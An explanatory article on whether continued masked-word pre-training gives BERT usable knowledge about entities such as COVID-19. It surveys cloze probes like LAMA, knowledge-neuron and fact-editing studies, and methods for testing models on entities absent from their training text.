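# Whether continued pre-training gives BERT entity knowledge it can use, and how this is tested

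## BERT, masked-word training and continued pre-training

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It takes in a passage of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, instead of writing text, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the passage. A small extra layer on top can then use those vectors to classify the passage, for example, or to pick out the names in it. BERT learned to produce these vectors by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. People who want to use it on a subject that those texts cover badly often repeat this training on new text first, which is usually called continued pre-training. Many of them hope that the model will also learn facts from the new text. Whether it does, and whether the facts then affect its answers, are separate questions. People usually measure success by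 a score on some later task, which doesn't directly answer either question.

### What BERT is

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Both are bidirectional encoders, meaning that the vector for each word draws on the words to its left and right. GPT and similar models are causal, meaning that each position draws only on what came before it, which suits them to producing text one word at a time.

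BERT was trained on the BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words, excluding lists and tables). Devlin and colleagues do not date their copy of Wikipedia, but it can be no later than October 2018, when their paper appeared. The training text therefore cannot contain the name COVID-19, which dates from February 2020.

### Learning from hidden words

In masked language modelling, the hidden-word exercise, a program picks 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in every case. Devlin and colleagues use the example "my dog is hairy". If the program picks the last word, the model usually receives "my dog is ___", sometimes "my dog is apple" and sometimes the original sentence, and the right answer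 is always "hairy". The program leaves some chosen tokens unchanged and swaps others for random ones because blanks never occur in later use. Since any ordinary-looking word might be a target, the model has to keep a useful vector for every word.

For each chosen position the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Training tries to make this loss small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

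Here $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, $\tilde{x}$ the passage after the changes and $\theta$ the weights. If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.02, the loss for that word is $-\log 0.02$, or about 3.91. Training then adjusts the weights to make "hairy" more probable there. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69.

Every blank enters the formula's sum in the same way, whether filling it requires grammar, as in "my dog ___ hairy", or geography, as in "Lima is the capital of ___". A falling loss therefore shows that the model predicts the text better, but not what it learned in order to do so.

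Researchers usually report this loss as perplexity, which is $e^L$. If a model gives one hidden word a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.02, its losses average 2.30 and its perplexity is $e^{2.30}$, or 10. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) measured BERT-base's perplexity on political comments from Reddit as 19.54. After continued pre-training on a million Reddit comments about the news, it was 8.36. Perplexities can be compared only when they are measured on the same text.

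### How a new name enters the model

BERT's vocabulary is fixed before pre-training begins. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits any word missing from the vocabulary into pieces that are in it. A comparison in *ANNA* (2022) shows "COVID-19" split into CO, ##VI, ##D, a hyphen and 19, where ## marks a piece that continues a word.

Each of those pieces has a starting vector, which BERT learned from other text where the piece appeared, none of it related to the disease. BERT therefore starts with no meaning for the name as a whole, and can use only the vectors of its pieces and the rest of the sentence.

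The pieces that BERT's tokenizer splits a word into sometimes hint at its meaning. *Inexpensive Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives the example of "dementia", which BERT receives as dem, ##ent and ##ia. In one biomedical dataset, 82% of the words that end in "-ia" belong to the name of a disease, so the last piece is a good clue. But it is misleading for "euthymia", which is a normal, stable mood. *CancerBERT* (2021) gives the example of HER2, a gene that matters in breast cancer. The tokenizer splits it into HER and 2, and neither piece has much to do with the gene.

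One remedy is to enlarge the vocabulary. *RobBERT-2022* (2022) added 2,774 tokens to a Dutch relative of BERT before training it further, because words such as "corona" and "COVID-19" were missing. Adding a name to the vocabulary gives it a single token, but the model still has to learn from text what the name means.

### Three stages of training

Pre-training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them. BERT's pre-training ran for a million steps, or roughly 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, and took four days on 16 Google TPU chips for the base model.

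Continued pre-training starts from BERT's pre-trained weights and repeats the masked-word training on new text. It needs no labels. In the ordinary version, every weight can still change, including the vectors for the word pieces. Training is usually much shorter than the original pre-training.

Fine-tuning needs labels, such as claims marked true or false. A new layer replaces the one that predicted hidden words. For a two-way decision with BERT-base, the new layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, and its input is the vector of a special marker at the start of the passage. Training then adjusts the new layer and all the old weights together, typically in two to four passes over the labelled examples. Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers and leaves the lower ones stable. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*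 (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) cites this result.

Continued pre-training makes the model better at predicting hidden words, but in the later task, called the downstream task, a new output layer chooses a label instead. A fact that helps the model fill in a blank may or may not help the new layer choose a label.

### Text from the subject and text from the task

The new text in the middle stage usually comes from one of two sources, and *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gave the two methods their standard names. Domain-adaptive pre-training uses a large body of text from the subject area. Task-adaptive pre-training uses the task's own training examples with the labels removed, which is far less text but much closer to what the model will process in the task.

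Gururangan and colleagues tried both domain-adaptive and task-adaptive pre-training on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same basic design but more training text (160 GB). For domain-adaptive pre-training, they collected 2 to 8 billion tokens in each of four areas and trained for 12,500 steps, about one pass. For task-adaptive pre-training, they made 100 passes over the task's text, hiding different words each time. *COVID-Twitter-BERT* (2020), an early domain-adaptive model for the pandemic, was trained on 22.5 million tweets from the first months of 2020.

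Most results in this field are macro F1 scores. For each class, precision $p$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of the class's examples that the model finds. F1 combines them as $2pr/(p+r)$, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. If 90 of 100 claims are true and 10 are false, a model that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 47.4, the average of 94.7 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones.

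These are some of the macro F1 scores that Gururangan and colleagues report, averaged over five runs. In the last column, the extra text came from an area unrelated to the task.

| Task | No extra training | Subject text | Task text | Both | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation in a research paper | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Is a news article extremely partisan? | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
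| Is a product review helpful? | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Is a film review positive? | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Relevant text helps, and the last column makes it hard to attribute the gains to extra training alone. The citation task is a partial exception, but it is noisy, with 139 test examples and a standard deviation of 5.8 points before any adaptation. None of the four tasks clearly requires knowing facts about particular things, though. A model could get better at recognizing positive film reviews just by getting used to how people write about films.

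A better fit to the text does not reliably bring a better task score either. In the news domain, RoBERTa's masked-word loss rose slightly after continued pre-training, from 1.08 to 1.16, yet its average score on partisan articles improved. In Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiments, continued pre-training cut BERT's perplexity by more than half. This raised macro F1 from 34.19 to 37.76 when they fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled comments, but made almost no difference with 320,000 (49.44 against 49.51).

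### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

BERT is old for its field but still heavily used. In June 2026, the *BERT community* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 41.8 million downloads for one version of BERT-base. The main replacement is ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024). It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, with 30% of tokens hidden instead of BERT's 15%, and it accepts passages of 8,192 tokens. Others have since extended the design to more languages. mmBERT covers more than 1,800, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) presents Icelandic versions with 12 million to 1 billion weights. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, November 2026) presents a small encoder with 31 million weights that scores 86.0 on GLUE, a standard set of English tasks, compared with 84.7 for BERT-base. It is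 trained mainly to detect which words a second model has replaced.

Much larger generative models can do most of the same jobs, but an encoder needs little enough computing power to run on every document in a collection, and it is often nearly as good at sorting and labelling. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), large models did not consistently beat the best fine-tuned encoder on the diagnostic tasks, although they did far better on a reasoning task. Encoders also suit hospitals, where privacy rules may keep records on local machines with limited computing power. He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) built German medical encoders with this in mind in *The word and the way*. They found that continued pre-training worked well for medical text in fairly ordinary language, while training from scratch worked better for highly specialised clinical notes.

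Continued pre-training still improves newer models. In English, Touchent and de la Clergerie raised ModernBERT-base's average macro F1 on 11 biomedical tasks from 74.9 to 77.7 by continuing masked-word training on medical text. Temporarily switching to causal training raised it to 78.0. The switch helped more in French, which they suggest is because the French starting model had not been trained on biomedical sources, whereas ModernBERT probably had. Also, however large an encoder's training set is, it contains nothing about diseases, products and people that appeared after the data ended.

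### Entities and the question about them

An entity is a particular named thing, such as a person, product, event or disease. Entity knowledge means facts about an entity that a reader couldn't work out from its name or the sentence it appears in. Someone who had never heard of COVID-19 could tell from "the patient recovered from COVID-19" that it is an illness, but they would have to learn elsewhere that it often causes loss of smell.

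Entities that were absent from the original training text are convenient for testing, because BERT starts with no facts about them and the experimenter controls what it reads. Gevers and Daelemans (2024), in *Bag of Lies*, used COVID-19 in this way. If BERT judges claims about the disease more accurately after training to fill in hidden words in articles about it, the higher score alone cannot distinguish between three possibilities. BERT may have learned facts about COVID-19 and use them when it labels a claim. It may have learned facts that the new output layer does not use. Or it may have learned no such facts, and have improved only because it became familiar with words like "quarantine" and the style of medical writing.

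## What it means for a fact to be stored in a model's weights

"BERT has learned a fact" can mean at least three things, and an experiment can establish one without establishing the others. For example, BERT's continued pre-training might include many articles saying that COVID-19 often causes loss of smell.

A fact is *stored* if it has left a trace in the model's weights. Before continued pre-training, BERT might complete "A common symptom of COVID-19 is loss of ___" with "appetite" and give "smell" a probability of 0.01. If that probability then rises to 0.05, the rise is evidence of a trace even though "appetite" still comes first, as long as it is specific to COVID-19. If "smell" also became more likely as a symptom of a broken leg, BERT may only have learned that the word is common.

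The fact is *recallable* if the model can produce it when prompted. Here, that means the model ranks "smell" first for the blank, preferably in differently worded sentences too.

The fact is *used* if an answer on a downstream task depends on it. Suppose a fine-tuned BERT labels the claim "COVID-19 can take away a person's sense of smell" as true. It uses the fact only if it would have been less likely to assign that label without the fact, for instance if the articles had stated that the disease leaves smell intact.

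To use a fact, a model must have stored it but doesn't have to be able to recall it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) points out that a downstream model could use a correct answer that BERT ranks high but not first. So whether a model passes a recall test does not settle whether it can use the fact.

### The LAMA probe

The usual test of recall is a cloze probe, a sentence that states a fact with one word missing. Petroni and colleagues built the best-known collection, LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Most of its questions start as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The researchers wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". Filling in the subject and blanking out the object gives "Dante was born in ___". The model, without any fine-tuning, then ranks about 21,000 candidate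 words for the blank. The researchers count the fact as known if the right word ranks first. If a question has several right answers, they remove all but the one being tested from the ranking. Every answer has to be a single token, which rules out "COVID-19" because BERT's tokenizer splits it into five.

The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations. Averaged over the relations, BERT-base ranked the right word first 31.1% of the time and BERT-large 32.3%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. A system that extracts triples from text scored 33.8%, although Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to state the facts and generous help matching names. BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5%) and much worse on many-to-many relations (24.3%). In a separate part of LAMA, it got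 only 1.4% of birth dates right.

Many of the errors were near misses. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked the right answer, Florence, second, after Rome and ahead of Naples, Milan and Bologna. The right word was in the top ten for about 60% of the Wikidata facts.

Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text might become "a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text. They regarded the scores as a lower bound, because another template sometimes worked better. They also warned that BERT might have answered correctly by relying on which words often occur together, without understanding the sentences that state the facts. The scores are now out of date, since they describe models from 2018 and earlier, but people still test recall in much the same way.

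### Guessing from the name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT often bases its answers on how a name sounds. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT-base answers French. It answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Albanian for Orane Demazis, another French speaker. Its correct answer about Marais is therefore weak evidence that it has any facts about him.

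To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed the easy questions in two steps. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT about each part of a person's name, with sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the question about that person. They did the same for cities and countries. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

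They also tested a version of BERT-base that receives a single vector for the entity in place of its name. Another program had learned this vector from Wikipedia's text and links, and BERT's own layers were unchanged. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with entity vectors instead of names |
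|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Answer not in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The last column makes it unlikely that the remaining questions are simply harder, because removing the helpful names hardly changes the score when the model can't see the name. Still, the nine points that BERT-base lost are not a count of its guesses. BERT may have known some of the deleted facts as well as being able to guess them, and some of the surviving names may contain hints that the filters missed.

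### Guessing from the question

The wording of the question also helps a model guess the answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that the five most common answers to a relation in LAMA cover 48% of its questions on average. They built a second set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, but made every answer to a relation occur equally often, so that the top five cover only 7.8%. BERT-large's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, compared with 58% on LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

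Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT-large's predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. They describe this as guided guessing, in which the wording suggests a set of likely answers and the subject moderately shifts the choice among them.

A prompt can also score higher without expressing the right relation. For the LAMA questions about where someone worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. Replacing it with "x was born in y" raised the score to 40.3%, even though the new template is about birthplace, because it favours places that are common answers in the test.

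BERT's drop on WIKI-UNI probably overstates the role of guessing. Balancing the answers adds more rare ones, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does worse on answers that appear less often in its training text. BERT's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is also far above the roughly 1.7% that a single fixed answer per relation would score. BERT seems to have some facts about the subjects, although names can still help it guess on WIKI-UNI.

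Higher scores after worked examples are weak evidence, at least for BERT, that a model stores facts that a bare question misses. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that putting a few examples before the question, such as another person and their birthplace, raises scores drastically, which suggests that models can recall much more than a bare question shows. Cao and colleagues tested this for BERT and found that the examples mostly helped it choose the right type of answer, such as a city instead of a year. Among answers of the right type, the correct one moved up or down in the ranking more or less at random.

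*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes altering LAMA's questions by inserting a negation or putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research area, adding negations or irrelevant statements sharply reduces BERT's accuracy. This suggests that BERT may judge claims poorly, since a single "not" can reverse the correct label.

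An entity like COVID-19 makes some of this easier to control. The experimenter can test BERT on the same sentences before and after continued pre-training, so any hints in the name and wording are the same both times. The control is still only partial, because the new text can also change which answers BERT is likely to give for a particular wording. For example, BERT might fill in "Loss of ___" with "smell" for every disease.

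### Feed-forward layers as memories

According to the most influential account, any trace a fact leaves in the weights is in the feed-forward networks. Each of BERT's 12 or 24 layers has two main parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the passage, and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. In BERT-base, the feed-forward networks contain about 57 million of the 110 million weights.

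Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the calculation as follows, leaving out some constants:

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the rows of two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$. The network takes the inner product of $x$ with each key $k_i$. The function $f$ keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero, or close to it. The network then multiplies each value $v_i$ by the output of $f$ for its key and adds up the products. For example, if $x \cdot k_1 = 2$ and $x \cdot k_2 = -3$, it adds $2v_1$ and little or nothing of $v_2$. Each key-value pair belongs to one neuron, and BERT-base has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all.

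On this account, a key might respond to a passage about symptoms of COVID-19, and its value might make "smell" more likely in the blank. To test whether keys respond to such recognizable content, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students in natural language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

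The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that actually followed the text that most activated the key up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%), but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of these key-value memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. The model was causal, so none of these findings directly concerns BERT. Researchers still use this account. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features that a separately trained network extracts.

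### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to BERT-base. They looked for neurons that matter for a particular fact, using 27,738 facts and about nine differently worded sentences for each. For a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron $w$ an attribution score:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

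$P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and $\bar{w}$ is the activation the sentence normally produces. The integral adds up the changes in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to $\bar{w}$, so the score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 normally and 0.5 with the neuron switched off, the score is 0.1. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

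For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. From these, they kept only the neurons shared by most of the sentences for the same fact, to remove those that respond to a particular wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the threshold until the average was between two and five, so the small number isn't a finding. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

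Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.0% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.2%. For a similar number of neurons chosen only for being very active, suppression lowered the probability by 1.5% and amplification lowered it by 1.3%. The suppression result partly follows from how they chose the fact's neurons, since a high score already means that switching the neuron off hurts the answer.

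A test on web text is more independent. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, compared with 0.019 in passages that mentioned only the subject. For the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, the neurons activated strongly on sentences stating the fact and hardly at all on a sentence recommending the city to visitors.

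Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the values of these neurons. The model ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none when they changed random neurons. All their experiments tested whether the model could recall stored facts by filling in a blank. They left open whether a model can use such facts more generally, for example in reasoning.

### Does finding a fact show where it is?

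Two objections have weakened this account. The first, from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is that these neurons hold patterns of which words go together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is a mistake. Niu and colleagues ran the same search on BERT for the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, in the same top layers as the supposed facts. Suppressing them shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to.

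They also examined ROME, a later editing method, on the causal model GPT-2 XL. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After a similar edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". A person who believed the new fact would presumably answer consistently in each case. This is a good reason to test a fact in several wordings, although a poor edit doesn't show that facts learned in ordinary training depend as much on wording.

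In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised the second objection, which concerns where facts are stored. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a causal model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restored the original vectors in a few layers at a time to see where the probability recovered.

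Editing did not work best in the layers where tracing located a fact, as it should have if the fact were stored there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Some layers are good for editing regardless of where tracing locates the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can override the model's answer, but not that training put the fact there. This matters less for continued pre-training, where every weight can change and nobody has to choose a location. But it does mean that we can't tell whether BERT has stored a fact by inspecting a few neurons.

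### What BERT can tell apart

Entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to the right encyclopedia entry, is another way to examine what is in the weights. "Thor", for example, might refer to a film or a comic-book character. In *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking*, Broscheit (2020) added a classifier to BERT-base that chooses among 700,000 Wikipedia entries for each token. Broscheit trained two versions on Wikipedia, one that updated only the classifier and one that also updated BERT's weights. Broscheit then fine-tuned both on a standard set of news articles and compared them with plain BERT, which learned the task from those articles alone.

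Plain BERT reached an F1 of 49.6 on the test articles. The version frozen during the Wikipedia stage reached 64.7, and the fully trained version reached 74.8. Broscheit attributes the first 15-point gap to entity knowledge that BERT already had, and the next 10 points to knowledge it gained from the extra training.

The first gap is hard to interpret because the classifier could have learned much about the entities itself. It has roughly 540 million weights of its own, almost five times as many as BERT-base, and it learned from 8.8 million labelled passages that plain BERT never had. The result does show that BERT's vectors differ enough between entities for a classifier to separate them, but telling the film from the character requires few facts about either. The second gap is better evidence that training can add entity information to BERT's own weights, although that training used entity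 labels, which ordinary continued pre-training lacks.

Broscheit also tested whether the extra entity knowledge helped with other tasks. It made no difference to question answering, translation or most of the GLUE tasks, but it improved results by 2% on a small GLUE task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Either BERT did not use the extra knowledge or the tasks did not require it. Broscheit leaned towards the second explanation and noted a lack of tasks that test entity knowledge.

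*Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020) added a memory with one learned vector for each of a million Wikipedia entities to a model the size of BERT-base. The model scored 37.4% on LAMA's Wikidata facts, against 31.8% for a version with about as many weights but no such memory between its layers. This design makes it clear which weights belong to which entity, but the list of entities is fixed in advance, so a new disease would have no vector.

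### From training text to answers

In most of these studies, researchers had to guess what text about an entity their models had been trained on. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) removed much of that uncertainty in *LMEnt*. They marked about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained 12 causal models with up to a billion weights on the text. For any entity, they can look up every passage about it and when in training the model was given that passage.

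The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted a right answer better than the number about either one or the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. The models answered about 7% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Among facts with more than ten passages mentioning both, the models also did somewhat better when the text used both names in full instead of "he" or "the city". This last result is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing it by rewriting the text.

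These findings fit Petroni and colleagues' early suspicion about words that occur together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) had already argued for a causal link between such properties of the training text and a model's answers. In the COVID-19 example, the number of passages that name both the disease and the loss of smell would be a better guide to the model's answer than the total number of articles about the pandemic.

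Frequent pairs are also harder to override with false context. Gottesman and colleagues gave their models a false statement followed by a query, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The models were less likely to repeat the false answer when the true one had often appeared with the subject in training. Checking claims is a similar task, because the claim given to the model may be false.

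### Stored facts that stay out of reach

Recent work on large generative models draws a sharper distinction between facts a model stores and facts it can recall. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls facts that a model encodes but does not express "hidden knowledge". In extreme cases, a model encodes the right answer perfectly but almost never produces it, even over many attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in a benchmark built from Wikipedia, and that most of their remaining errors are failures of recall. These failures are concentrated in rare facts and reversed questions. For example, a model trained on "COVID-19 causes loss of smell" might name the symptom when asked about the disease, but fail to name the disease when asked about the symptom. Letting the models reason before they answer helped, but BERT has no such step. BERT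 is also far smaller, so the 95% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

An artificial setting makes it easiest to see whether a network uses a stored fact. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes building a feed-forward network that holds a known list of facts, freezing it and placing it inside a one-layer transformer. The transformer learns to find a key among filler tokens and return the matching answer. The researchers then swap in a feed-forward network that holds different answers. A transformer that uses the stored facts will give the new answers, while one that memorized the facts in its attention weights will keep giving the old ones. The transformers could pass this test, but the setup that worked restricted them, for example by removing the connections that let information bypass the feed-forward network.

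A follow-up, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), compares how accurate such a store is alone and inside the transformer, using 2,048 facts and stores of different sizes. Its usefulness inside the transformer depends on the margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores the wrong ones. BERT has no removable store, so an experimenter who wants to swap its facts has to change its training text.

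## What a model can infer about an entity it has never seen

A test that uses unseen entities depends on evidence that they were absent from the original training text. It also has to allow for what a model can infer from an entity's name and the rest of the sentence.

### What counts as unseen

An entity is unseen if the model's original training text never mentions it under any name. An entity that has only been renamed does not qualify. For example, a memorial site in St. Louis from the 1930s became Gateway Arch National Park in 2018. Older text lacks the new name but contains plenty of information about the site.

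An entity is unseen if the model's training text contains nothing about it. A wrong answer doesn't prove this, because a model can fail to recall things it has read about many times. To ensure that an entity is unseen, the experimenter has to choose one that arose after the training text was collected, invent one, or keep text about it out of the training.

### Entities that arose later

Choosing a recent entity is the easiest method, because it works with existing models, but it requires knowing when the training text ends. This is easy for BERT, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018 at the latest, but models trained on web pages are harder to date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' perplexity on monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. One model's training text included Wikipedia as of March 2023, yet the model fitted versions from 2019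 best, because web collections contain many old copies. Another collection excluded everything from wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. A list of sources is therefore a poor guide to what a model was trained on, though an entity newer than the newest page in a collection is still safe to treat as unseen.

Many new entities also require little new knowledge. In *TempEL*, Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-large to match mentions in Wikipedia to the right entries, and counted a match as correct if the right entry was among the model's top 64 candidates. After fine-tuning on data from the start of 2018, the model found 83.5% of the entries that were new a year later, but only 76.9% of those that had existed throughout. Of 100 new entries the researchers examined, about 68 were recurring events, such as the 2018 edition of a yearly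 tennis tournament, and about 22 had been split off from existing pages.

Entries about COVID-19 made up 24% of the new entries in the data for the start of 2021. Models fine-tuned on other years scored up to 14 points lower on these than on other new entries, which Zaporojets and colleagues attribute to knowledge that BERT lacked. Near-identical entries, such as one on the pandemic in Portland, Oregon, may also have made the correct entry harder to pick out.

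COVID-19 is only partly new to BERT. The word "coronavirus" is much older than the disease, and coronaviruses also cause SARS and MERS, which Wikipedia covered long before BERT's release in 2018. BERT could correctly judge the claim "The new coronavirus spreads from person to person" based on its training text about SARS. A claim about loss of smell is a better test, because that isn't a typical symptom of SARS.

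### Invented entities

An experimenter who invents an entity has no dates to check and decides every fact about it. But the entity still needs a name, and a model may be able to infer facts from it. *The KITMUS Test*, described below, takes the names of its invented people from the 20,000 most common surnames in the US census. These include Mujica, which suggests a Spanish-speaking family, and Chichester, which is also an English city. If the invented fact were that Mujica speaks Spanish, BERT might guess it from the name, as it did with the French and Italian names in Poerner and colleagues' experiments. Randomly assigned facts, such as occupations, largely avoid this problem.

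A model can also infer a convincing answer about a real person from their surname. *NoLBERT* (Kakhbod and Li, 2025) trained an encoder only on text from 1976 to 1995 and had it complete sentences of the form "Barack Obama is a United States ___". The probability of "president" was 0.08 for Obama but 0.45 for George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, close to the 0.54 for Bill Clinton, who was president during the training period. The model also answered "president" when the name was just "Bush", an association it had presumably learned from text about George W. Bush's father. The younger Bush was governor of Texas by 1995, so the training text may mention him, but it can't mention his presidency.

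Nonsense names would remove such hints, but BERT might then do badly just because the word pieces in those names mean nothing together.

### Text withheld from training

The remaining method is to keep text about a real entity out of the training data. The experimenter can then compare a model trained without that text to one trained with it. But an existing model has already learned from the text, so the experimenter has to train a new one from random weights.

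*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers chose sets of trivia questions, deleted every document relevant to them from C4, a large collection of web text, and trained a new model on the rest. On questions that had had many relevant documents, the new model did much worse than a model trained on all of C4, which is good evidence that those documents had supplied the answers. Both models did badly on questions that had had few. Because the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, the researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had removed.

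A simpler method is to withhold all text written after a certain date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* for ChronoBERT, a series of 26 encoders. They trained the first by making dozens of passes over 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000. They then continued the masked-word training one year at a time, saving a model for each year up to 2024. To check whether each model had seen text from after its cutoff, they asked it to name the president inaugurated after a given election. Some of the answers are below.

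| Training text ends in | 1992 | 2000 | 2008 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Roosevelt | Roosevelt | Roosevelt | Hoover | Hoover | Washington |
| 2008 | Clinton | Bush | Bush | Obama | Bush | Wilson |
| 2009 | Clinton | Clinton | Obama | Obama | Obama | Wilson |
| 2016 | Clinton | Bush | Obama | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2017 | Clinton | Bush | Obama | Trump | Trump | Monroe |
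| 2020 | Clinton | Bush | Obama | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| 2021 | Clinton | Clinton | Obama | Trump | Biden | Biden |

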